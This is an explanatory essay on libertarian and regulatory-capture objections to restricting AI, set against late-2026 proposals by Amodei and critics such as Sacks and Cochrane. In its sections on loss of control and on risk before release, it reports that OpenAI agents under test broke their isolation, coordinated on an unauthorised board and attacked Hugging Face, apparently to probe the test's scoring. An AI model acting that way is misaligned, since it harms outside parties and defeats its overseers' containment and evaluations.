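# Libertarian and regulatory-capture objections to restricting new technologies, and whether they hold for AI

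## The objections and the kinds of rule they are aimed at

Critics of technology regulation, many of them libertarians, argue that restricting a new technology often does more damage than leaving it alone, and that established firms tend to end up shaping the rules. Economists developed much of this argument by studying railways, trucking and taxis. In autumn 2026 it became a common reply to the largest AI companies, which had begun asking governments to regulate them.

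On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for a federal law that would bind his own firm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successor, and slowing the most advanced work in general. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for limits within hours. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, answered that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small developers can't.

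Others had already made harsher criticisms. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a reply to an earlier Amodei essay, likened the plan to the government-backed cartels of the 1930s. OpEdNews' *Big AI* reports that four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that they had colluded to slow the technology down. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' request came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

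Sacks and Amodei could both be right, Sacks about who would profit from such a law and Amodei about the danger. To judge whether Sacks's point defeats the proposal, we need to separate several objections that critics usually make together.

### Three objections

1. Restriction makes things worse. If a law slows the careful developers while careless or hostile ones carry on, the harm it was meant to reduce may grow. That is a backfire, and it is a stronger charge than saying that a rule costs more than it is worth.
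2. The regulated firms capture the regulation. Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from the influence of the regulated industry or another organised group. The usual explanation is that a company with billions at stake will send lobbyists, while a citizen with a few dollars at stake won't even follow the hearings.
3. Licensing protects insiders. When people need a permit to do some kind of work, those who already hold one gain from keeping others out, and they often sit on the board that issues it. The permit is then a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or legal requirement that newcomers must meet and that shields incumbents (the firms or professionals already established in the market) from competition.

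Any of these objections can hold while the others fail. Legislators could pass a ban without any industry lobbying, and it could still backfire by driving users to foreign products with fewer safeguards. Conversely, four companies might lobby for a testing rule because only they can afford to comply with it, but the tests might still catch a model that would have helped somebody make a pathogen. By the definition above this isn't yet capture, because the public may have gained more than it lost. A critic who alleges capture has to show that the firms' influence left the public worse off, not just that the firms profited.

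Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, interpreted it as business interests winning out over safety. Six weeks later Sacks accused the company of wanting rules so burdensome that only very large companies could comply. Both accusations are about capture, but the first calls for stricter rules and the second for lighter ones.

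Sacks himself tends to join the backfire charge to the capture charge. In August he called an earlier plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) has his forecast: models would wait in line, China would win, and the whole thing would become "pure regulatory capture". But those are separate predictions. A queue holds up Anthropic's models too, and it favours incumbents only if they can wait more cheaply than newcomers can. (They probably can, since they have other products on sale while they wait.)

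### Frontier models, open weights and the harms at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies build them, mainly because of the cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, where xAI and Meta also compete, and several Chinese developers compete with them. Lawmakers often measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, called floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The leading models take about 10^27 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

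The title of that article refers to a dispute about where a law should start to apply. Sacks objects to a cutoff of 10^25, a hundredth of the frontier figure, because it would cover smaller developers. Anthropic used the same number in a framework it published in June 2026, but added a second condition. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would bind only a developer that passes 10^25 and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below both dollar thresholds would be exempt even if it trained a large model. Whether the rules create a barrier to entry therefore depends largely on whether Congress keeps the second condition.

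An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the weights), so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3 are prominent examples. Open-weight models give small firms a cheap alternative to the big labs' products, and The American Conservative suggests that they are the real target of the proposed rules. Users can also strip out the safeguards, which is why safety advocates worry about models that people can download and customise, as VandeHei and Allen note.

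The proposals also differ in the harms they address. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, along with loss of control and economic disruption. Loss of control means that a system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can't reliably stop it. His example is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He grants that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worries about the same behaviour in a more capable swarm.

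Ordinary consumer harm is a separate matter. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, puts deepfakes and child safety under this heading and would regulate them quite differently from frontier risks. The distinction matters for a libertarian objection in particular. A buyer who picks a bad chatbot has at least made a choice, and libertarians would mostly let the buyer make it. A person who dies in an engineered epidemic chose nothing. Economists call that kind of cost an externality: a cost or risk that an activity places on people who did not agree to it and get no payment for it. Most libertarians accept some rule against harming bystanders, so against externalities they usually have to argue that the proposed rule won't work, or that it costs too much. (The line isn't clean. A deepfake can ruin somebody who never touched the product.)

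### The rules a government can choose among

"Regulating AI" covers at least seven different things.

- Liability after harm. The injured party sues, and the company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Amodei wants this to continue alongside any new statute, in a passage that thezvi quotes and endorses: a company that had complied with the statute could still lose in court.
- Disclosure. The company must publish or report certain facts. Under two state laws, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, the biggest developers of frontier models must make their safety frameworks public and tell state officials about critical incidents, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, explain.
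- Independent audit. An outsider checks what the company says about itself. An Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Amodei's "embedded evaluators", who would have roughly the access of an employee, are a more intrusive version that he models on bank supervision.
- Approval before training or release. The developer must submit to tests, and a regulator can forbid the next step on the basis of the results. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports Amodei's request of June 2026 for a regime like the one for aircraft, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.
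- Developer licences. A company must hold government permission to train or release any model above a set threshold. Approval is a judgement on a model, whereas a licence is a judgement on a company, and losing it would stop all of the company's work above the line. A law that forbade anyone to train past 10^27 operations without a permit would be an example. Amodei's November outline does mention licences, but for the testers: Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes government agencies or licensed third parties examining the models.
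- Limits on professional use. The law reserves a kind of work for licensed people and keeps AI out of it, or lets AI in only under their supervision. A state might forbid a chatbot to offer psychotherapy, for instance. The size of the model is irrelevant to such a rule.
- A halt. Nobody may train models beyond a certain level, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked for a pause in an open letter in 2023. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

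Proposals usually combine several of these kinds of rule. Amodei's November outline includes disclosure, audit and approval, plus a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. An objection to a whole proposal is therefore hard to assess until the critic says which part it concerns.

### How the objections fare against different rules

Sacks's complaint about fixed costs is strong against a developer licence, because the applicant has to pay before earning anything. It has little force against liability, since a start-up whose product injures nobody pays no damages (though it may have to buy insurance). It is also weak against disclosure, which costs little, at least compared with training a frontier model. The problem with liability is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit is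 weakest in the cases that worry safety advocates most.

The objection about delay applies mainly to rules that require approval before a product is sold. An audit done while the product is on sale doesn't delay it, but the auditor's fee could still lead to capture. Anthropic's October draft would have let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the pay didn't depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That condition rules out payment for a favorable finding, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

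The natural worry about a halt is that it would backfire if it covered one country and its rivals kept going. Amodei objects that authoritarian states might build the technology first. The fixed-cost complaint hardly applies, because a halt stops the incumbents before anyone else. The American Conservative makes a cartel argument about pacing that could also apply to a halt. It argues that the leading firms lose money on the race, and that a slower one would let them cut spending without fear that more aggressive competitors would overtake them.

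With limits on professional use, the insiders are instead therapists or lawyers, and AI companies, large and small, are the newcomers. Research on licensed occupations applies directly to these laws but only by analogy to developer licences, and anyone who draws that analogy has to argue for it.

### Six questions, in order

Talk of capture and cartels tempts a reader to begin with who gains. That comes too early, since a gain to Anthropic means one thing if the rule prevents disasters and another if it prevents nothing. A better order is this:

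1. What does the rule do? Find the trigger, the firms it binds and the person who decides. Anthropic's October draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order. Under the November outline, regulators could block training, release or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Both fit the description "Anthropic's plan".
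2. Does it reduce the harm, compared with what would happen without it? The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI, with Amodei as its research director, withheld the full version of its early language model GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of fake news and spam. A false alarm about GPT-2 is poor evidence about systems vastly more capable. But the article's demand is fair: which decisions endanger people, on what evidence, and which safeguard would help? There is also the risk of empty compliance. thezvi accuses Anthropic of writing one safety document for California's law and keeping another that it treats as the real one.
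3. What does it cost? Delay has victims, although nobody can name them in advance. Amodei writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.
4. Who gains? If incumbents profit from a rule that works, the first thing to look for is a version that works as well and costs newcomers less, perhaps through an exemption or publicly funded testing. If there is no such version, the public has to weigh the lost competition against the safety.
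5. Can anyone enforce it? Regulators can inspect a handful of companies with enormous data centres. They can't do much about a copy of an open-weight model on a private server, or about a developer in a country that hasn't signed up.
6. Can the government undo a mistake? In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. That was quick to reverse, though Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who find this way of governing less transparent and less stable than a statute. A federal statute is harder to repeal, and more so if it includes preemption, the overriding of state laws on the same subject, because the states then can't try something else in the meantime. The question applies to leaving things alone as well: once a developer has published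 a model's weights, no later law can call back the copies.

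## Does restricting a technology always make things worse?

Some critics would reject a proposal to restrict AI without looking at its details, because they think governments should leave new technologies alone in general. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, says that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". If that's right, Congress should reject Amodei's outline whatever its details are.

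Most writers associated with the view that restricting a technology always makes things worse made a weaker claim. Each gave a reason why restrictions tend to go wrong, and each reason holds only under certain conditions.

### Reasons for leaving new technologies alone

One reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argued that no government could gather the facts it would need to run a whole economy from a single plan. Those facts are scattered among millions of people, and many are what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine stands idle. A table compiled for a ministry would have to leave out the details that matter. Prices get around this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people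 use less of it without knowing why.

An official likewise can't foresee what a rural hospital or a two-person software firm will do with a new AI model. A law that makes officials approve each use will therefore block some good ones, and nobody will ever find out which. Against a test of whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, the argument is weaker. Hayek granted that for scientific knowledge "a body of suitably chosen experts" may be best placed, though he added that someone still has to choose the experts. Prices are also less help here. The price of tin reflects scarcity because the people who use tin pay for it, whereas the price of an AI subscription leaves out the risk to people who never subscribed, unless a court makes the company pay. (Hayek's point does come back in another form. The people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that built it, so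 a regulator has to learn from them, and they can choose what to teach.)

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) turns the case for experiment into a default rule. Developers may go ahead unless somebody makes a compelling case that their invention will do serious harm, and people deal with other problems as they come up. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Under the precautionary principle, as Thierer defines it, developers must first prove that their invention will do no harm. He argues that people learn from mistakes, so a government that guards against every worst case also prevents the best cases, leaving everyone with fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. In a passage from a later book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he compares permissionless innovation to the presumption of innocence.

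Thierer writes that his position isn't absolutist, and he accepts that governments restrict uranium and bazookas. He says precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. An engineered epidemic would be tangible and catastrophic, and its deaths would be irreversible. People disagree about whether AI makes one probable or imminent. But requiring high probability fits badly with the benefit-cost analysis that Thierer also wants in every case. A 1% chance of killing a million people amounts to ten thousand expected deaths, which a benefit-cost analysis should count even though the event is improbable. His own examples don't meet the requirement either, since most people who owned a bazooka would presumably never fire it at anyone.

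The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based his case on safety itself. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, distinguish anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, from resilience, which means building up the wealth, knowledge and organisation to recover from harms that nobody predicted. To anticipate well, a regulator has to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy would work without making things worse. They think this is often impossible. Resilience takes less foresight but more growth, so a rule that slows growth can cost lives by a route that nobody notices. They cite an estimate by Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income cuts risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. (I.e. being richer is safer. The exact figure deserves some caution, because good health also helps people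 earn more.)

Wildavsky made exceptions too. In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, he says resilience is the inferior strategy under strict conditions, roughly when the authorities know what is coming, when, how and how much, and then act on it. *The Prophylactic Presidency*, an earlier article (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), makes an exception that matters more for AI, for a hypothetical situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause a catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". Trial and error means accepting small accidents to learn how to avoid large ones, so it fails if the first accident is a large one.

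In an article for Econlib, the economic historian Robert Higgs describes a "ratchet effect" in which the American government gave up much, but not all, of the power it had taken during each world war, so every crisis left the state larger than before. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Federal, state and local spending together rose from 7.5% of national output in 1913 to 12.1% in 1920, 19.7% in 1937 and 27% in 1960. Another Econlib article extends the pattern to surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2008.

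If Higgs is right, an agency that Congress created to deal with an AI emergency would probably outlast the emergency. That wouldn't show that the agency did harm. Some of the growth in government he documents is in pensions and health care, which voters may have wanted. He also attributes part of the growth to industrialisation, urbanisation and changes in ideology.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, combined several of these arguments in a 2024 essay on AI, which *Cochrane's Law*, by chandsooran, quotes at length. Cochrane writes that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political consequences of a new technology, and that excessive fear has done harm, as when Europe all but banned genetically modified food. He adds that regulators lack information and that the industries they regulate use them to keep out newcomers. Above all, he argues that governments can wait,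 because "There has always been time to learn". He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules that now govern the Boeing 737 without killing air travel.

Restricting a technology probably doesn't always make things worse. An air crash leaves investigators alive to study the wreck, and manufacturers can change the next plane. Cochrane asserts that AI will follow the same path, which his opponents deny, but his own essay contains a case that didn't. He thinks the Covid pandemic almost certainly came from an engineered virus, and concludes that gain-of-function research (which makes viruses more transmissible or more deadly in order to study them) needed regulating. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from. If Cochrane is right, millions of people died before anyone had time to learn, and a useful rule would have had to be in place beforehand.

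There is a further problem with the conclusion of the essay, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints. Cochrane argues that if consequences are unforeseeable then the regulatory state can't do anything about them, and he ends by telling readers to relax because "It's going to be great." Unforeseeable consequences are no basis for that forecast either. (The law professor Eugene Volokh, who admired the essay enough to post it, adds that he is somewhat more worried than Cochrane.)

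### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

The economist Albert Hirschman studied arguments of this kind. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture, discussed what he called the perverse effect, and his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* added two related arguments. He later defined all three in The American Prospect. Perversity is the claim that an intervention will have the opposite of its intended effect, futility is the claim that it will change nothing, and jeopardy is the claim that a new reform will endanger older, hard-won ones. Hirschman was suspicious of all three because he had found opponents of reform using them repeatedly since the French Revolution. But an overused argument can still be true in a particular case, so it helps to write down what would make each one true.

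A rule is worth having if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > B + C

where

- p₀ is the chance of the harm without the rule, over some fixed period such as ten years;
- p₁ is the chance of the same harm with the rule, over the same period;
- H is the size of the harm if it happens;
- B is the benefits forgone, such as a cure that arrives late or a product that nobody launches;
- C is the rule's other costs, including paperwork, officials' salaries, lost competition and lost liberties.

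H, B and C have to be in the same unit, say dollars. The left side is then the expected harm that the rule prevents. (Some rules make the harm smaller instead of less likely, for example by speeding up the response to an attack. For those rules H differs between the two cases, and the left side becomes p₀ × H₀ − p₁ × H₁.)

Perversity means p₁ > p₀, which makes the left side negative, so the rule fails even if B + C is zero. Futility means p₁ = p₀, which makes the left side zero, so the rule fails if B + C is at all above zero. Someone who argues from jeopardy can accept that the rule reduces the danger and still object that B + C is too large. Hirschman used "jeopardy" more narrowly, to mean the loss of an older achievement, which is one item within C.

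Thierer's warning about best cases that never happen concerns B. Cochrane's main fear is exactly what Hirschman called jeopardy. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*, a summary of the collection that includes his essay, quotes his claim that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, he argues that a regulator who had to approve a chatbot before release would begin by asking it who won the 2020 election, and approval would turn into censorship.

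Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, made a futility argument in 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers to know what a model could do before they had trained it. Smith doubted that anyone could know this, and expected companies to respond with safety assurances that nobody could check. He also thought the companies were already trying hard to limit the risks. If developers already take a precaution, a law requiring it doesn't reduce the danger, though it could still matter for a less careful newcomer or a company that later decides to drop the precaution.

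Critics often move from one of these claims to another. The blog Waggish, in a discussion of Hirschman's book, describes futility as a fallback for people who have had to give up the other two. The claims can't all be true of the same rule, since a rule that leaves a danger unchanged doesn't also increase it. They also need different evidence. A study finding that drug approval delays new medicines would be relevant to claim B, but that finding alone wouldn't show how many harmful drugs the regulator had stopped.

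A single success is enough to refute the claim that restricting a technology always makes things worse, and there are well-documented successes. Governments took the lead out of petrol, for example, and the lead in people's blood fell. This doesn't refute the conditional claims that a rule backfires when users can switch to something more dangerous, or that it does nothing when officials can't detect the forbidden activity. Those conditions didn't apply to leaded petrol, because refineries were few and easy to inspect, and they had other ways to make fuel that engines could burn. To use the conditional claims against an AI proposal, a critic has to show that the conditions hold for it.

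Some advocates of restriction make the opposite mistake when they argue that almost any restriction is worth trying because AI could kill everyone. H multiplies the difference between p₀ and p₁, so a larger H doesn't help a rule that leaves the probability unchanged, and it makes a rule that backfires worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is $10 trillion and a rule cuts its probability from 1% to 0.9%. The rule prevents $10 billion of expected harm, so it is worth having if it costs $5 billion but not if it costs $20 billion. If the rule instead raises the probability to 1.1%, it adds $10 billion of expected harm on top of its costs.

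Nobody can measure a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of something that has never happened, but a government doesn't need certainty to act. If its best estimate is that a rule lowers the chance even a little, a huge H does justify a large expense. The government still needs to explain how the rule lowers the chance, and the size of the catastrophe is no evidence that it does. Hirschman noticed that reformers also overused an argument, that disaster will follow unless we act. According to the summary of *The Rhetoric of Reaction* on Kris Yotam's wiki, his closing advice was to weigh the risks of both action and inaction.

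### What libertarian principles allow

Many libertarians would object to the inequality because it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. They think one person's rights shouldn't be traded for another person's convenience. On this view, a government may not stop a developer merely because doing so would produce a net gain, and a developer may not endanger bystanders merely because its customers will gain more than the bystanders lose.

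Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state, one that does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. In it, Nozick asks whether your right not to be injured by other people includes a right not to be exposed to a one-in-a-million chance of injury. If every such risk violates your rights, nobody may drive a car, but if no risk does, a stranger may endanger your life and you have a complaint only if you are hurt. Nozick didn't find a threshold in the natural-rights tradition for how much risk is acceptable. He considered letting people put others at risk as long as they compensated anyone they hurt, but compensation does little for a dead person, and many people would live in fear even if nothing ever happened to them.

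Nozick concluded that people may sometimes forbid an act that only might harm them, but must compensate those they stop if the prohibition puts them at a real disadvantage in ordinary life. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive and should get help with the cost of getting around. Few people train frontier models, so a company that had to stop would have a weaker claim to compensation than the driver. More important, Nozick's minimal state could restrict a sufficiently dangerous activity before anyone got hurt. A libertarian who accepts his account can still oppose a given AI law, but would have to explain why the danger is too small to justify restriction or why the law restricts too much.

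Economists reach a similar conclusion through externalities. If a neighbour's factory fills your child's air with lead dust, wanting the neighbour to pay for it is consistent with believing in free markets. Nate Soares, an AI-safety researcher, extends this to risk. He argues that a company that keeps the gains if a gamble succeeds, but leaves other people with the losses if it fails, is taking something from them even when it succeeds.

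Ordinary liability insurance won't fix this for the worst outcomes. An insurer could sell a developer cover against human extinction for next to nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore imagines "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer would pay everyone it puts at risk before any harm occurs. A developer that couldn't afford the payments would have to stop. Soares presents this as what consistent free-market principles would require, but he doesn't expect any government to set it up. He himself supports a shutdown enforced by states, as a last resort.

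An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the probability. American agencies value the prevention of one death at something like $10 million. At a 1% chance of killing every American, the developer would owe each of them $100,000, or about $34 trillion in all, which is roughly a year's output of the whole economy. At a chance of one in a million it would owe each person $10, about $3.4 billion in total, and a big AI company could pay that out of its revenue. (A real market would have the extra problem that some people would refuse at any price, so somebody would have to decide whether one refusal was enough to block the project.)

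### When a company can't pay for the damage

Most libertarians would prefer to let the courts handle harm after it happens. The economist Steven Shavell showed the main weakness of that approach in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A defendant that can't pay what a court orders, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has too little reason to be careful.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm worth $100 billion has a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. The firm can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and the other $99 billion of expected harm falls on the public. A $5 billion precaution that removed the danger completely would be well worth the money for the public, but a firm that thought only of its shareholders wouldn't spend $5 billion to save $1 billion. It would also go ahead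 with the project if it promised $20 billion of profit, although the expected harm is five times that.

In the Cato podcast, Cochrane says anyone who wants to regulate should first document a market failure, then show how a regulation could fix it, and also think about how regulators fail. The judgment-proof problem is a market failure, because lawsuits deter too little, at least when the harm could exceed a developer's assets. But it doesn't show that an approval agency would do better, because the agency might test for the wrong thing.

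Libertarians have three main replies.

Opponents of restriction dispute the probability of a catastrophe. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. If the chance is one in a million instead of 1%, the expected harm in the example falls from $100 billion to $10 million, and the public's uncompensated share is too small to justify a new agency. Someone who believes the lower number can therefore accept Shavell's argument and still oppose the agency. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thierer would make the person who wants a restriction show that the danger is real, while someone who starts from the bystander's rights would make the developer show that it is small. Neither side can currently prove much, so whether AI is restricted depends largely on who has to provide the proof.

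They also doubt that insurers could price the risk. Insurers set premiums from past losses, and there have been no losses of the relevant size. One event might also bankrupt every insurer at once. In the example, a fair premium would be $100 billion, the entire value of the firm, so compulsory insurance could amount to a ban. If officials set the premium instead, they become the planners whom Hayek distrusted. Soares's side can answer that when no insurer will accept a risk, the public is already carrying it without a premium. That's true, but an insurer may refuse because it knows too little about the risk, so a refusal is poor evidence that the danger is large. A law could instead require cover only up to, say, $10 billion. This would give insurers a reason to inspect developers and would pay for moderate accidents, though not for the catastrophe in the example.

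They also regard the state that would enforce the rule as a danger. An agency with the power to stop a dangerous model can also stop one that gives answers the government dislikes. Cochrane notes that Chinese authorities already do this. Enforcing a worldwide shutdown would take far more power than enforcing a testing rule, since inspectors would have to find and enter data centres everywhere. The inequality can account for this by including in C the chance of abuse multiplied by the damage it would do. The size of that term depends a lot on the wording of the law. A test for "harm to society" gives officials far more excuse to ask about elections than a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens.

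### Risk before release

A company that experiments on its own premises, with its own money, would seem to endanger only itself. On this view, third parties are at risk only when the company releases a product, so libertarians could at least insist that governments leave development alone.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence against that, because it happened during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

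Hugging Face hadn't agreed to any of this, and no customer was using the agents. Burglary is a crime even if the burglar takes nothing, and even Nozick's minimal state could act against an intrusion into somebody else's computers. So development can put third parties at risk before any release, as it did here.

It is less clear how much follows from this incident. If the damage was as slight as Amodei thinks, the courts may be enough, because Hugging Face could sue and OpenAI could easily pay. The judgment-proof problem would arise only if a much more capable swarm did much more damage, and predicting that means extrapolating from one incident. The worry is still reasonable, because the isolation itself failed and a stronger swarm would presumably test it harder.

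The incident also weakens the case for some restrictions people propose in response. A law requiring approval before a model goes on sale wouldn't have applied, because the damage happened during the kind of testing such a law requires. For this danger, p₁ would equal p₀ under that law, and if the required testing were badly supervised, p₁ might even be higher. A rule aimed at the actual failure would govern how developers isolate and monitor agents during training and testing.

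### Harm that nobody can undo, and rules that nobody repeals

Safety advocates often argue that a government should restrict first because it can repeal a mistaken rule but can't reverse a catastrophe. Higgs would question how easy the repeal is. His *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* quotes the sociologist William Graham Sumner's warning that nobody can experiment with a society and then just drop the experiment. Companies invest in complying with a rule, officials make careers of enforcing it, and people who would have been better off without it may never realize that.

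Governments do sometimes repeal restrictions, however. Cochrane's favourite examples are American airlines, trucks and telephones, which Congress and the regulators began to open to competition in the 1970s. The federal government had by then controlled airline fares and routes for about forty years, and travellers had overpaid for tickets, but fares eventually fell.

The comparison is harder when a rule delays medicine. A patient who dies while waiting for a treatment is as dead as one who dies in an epidemic, and repeal won't bring either of them back. The difference is in what is left afterwards. After a bad rule there is still a society that can notice the deaths, argue about them and change the law. After human extinction there isn't, and after a smaller catastrophe there may be a much weaker one. This is the situation in which Wildavsky and Weiner thought people would have to anticipate.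 It gives a reason to accept a higher cost for a rule that really does reduce an unrecoverable danger. (A libertarian can reply that a government which used its control over AI to make itself permanent would be hard to recover from too, and that belongs on the same scale.)

Legislators can make a rule easier to undo. They could write a law that expires after five years unless Congress renews it, or specify a test result that would end the restriction. Higgs's history suggests that Congress would often renew out of habit, but its members would at least have to vote, and critics would have a set date to present their evidence.

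Governments can also try to keep the errors small. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans expects some consequences of AI to be difficult to reverse. He recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. This approach keeps the benefits of trial and error without Cochrane's assumption that there will always be time. But it works only if the experiments stay small, and about 700 agents got out of one at Hugging Face.

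## What happened when earlier technologies were restricted

Cochrane and Thierer both appeal to how earlier technologies turned out, and so do people who want governments to regulate AI like medicines or aircraft. But this evidence is always incomplete, because nobody can observe the effects of a product that never reached the market. Nobody can say which patients would have been injured by a dangerous drug that a regulator blocked, or cured by a good drug that a company abandoned because approval would cost too much.

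To judge a restriction, a researcher therefore has to estimate what would have happened without it. Some researchers extend the trend from before the restriction, some look at a country that didn't adopt it, and others model the industry without it. Critics of these studies mostly dispute this estimate. The Cato Institute's *Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay on drug approval, describes one camp that thinks regulators approve drugs too readily and another that thinks they reject drugs too readily, and finds no obvious way to decide between the two.

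### New drugs after 1962

Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the American market under its existing power to reject unsafe drugs, but Congress still passed amendments in 1962 that tightened the rules. They required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, removed the deadline for the FDA to object, and put clinical trials under the agency's control.

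Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the 1962 drug amendments reduced the number of new drugs. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 genuinely new drugs a year, but companies introduced only 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

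That would be good news if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that buyers find out within a few years whether a drug works, so sales of the older drugs should have dropped if many had been useless, but they hardly did. He valued the missing drugs at what buyers would have gained from them beyond the price, subtracted what buyers no longer wasted on ineffective ones, and found a net loss of $330 million to $400 million a year, comparable to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. He thought Congress could have got much the same result by setting an arbitrary quota on new drugs.

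Critics mainly object that Peltzman blamed the law for whatever part of the decline in new drugs his equation couldn't explain. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers. One economist told Congress that the number of ambitious new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by using Britain as a control. British companies had access to the same science and had gone through the same scare, but until 1971 they didn't have to prove to the government that a drug was effective. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as the British one without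 the amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. Using fuller statistical models, they estimated that the amendments raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

Britain was an imperfect control because it introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that sold drugs in America had to meet American rules. Grabowski and colleagues point out that both facts would make the estimate too low. So the finding that the law slowed innovation is well supported, although Peltzman probably exaggerated how much.

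Whether patients lost overall is less certain. Steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works, because a doctor who sees some patients recover and others not may never learn that the drug does nothing. Government reviewers later examined about 3,400 products that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and judged about 1,000 ineffective. Many were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman mostly left out. Even his own data give some support to the law. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he put 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 in the worst category, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70.

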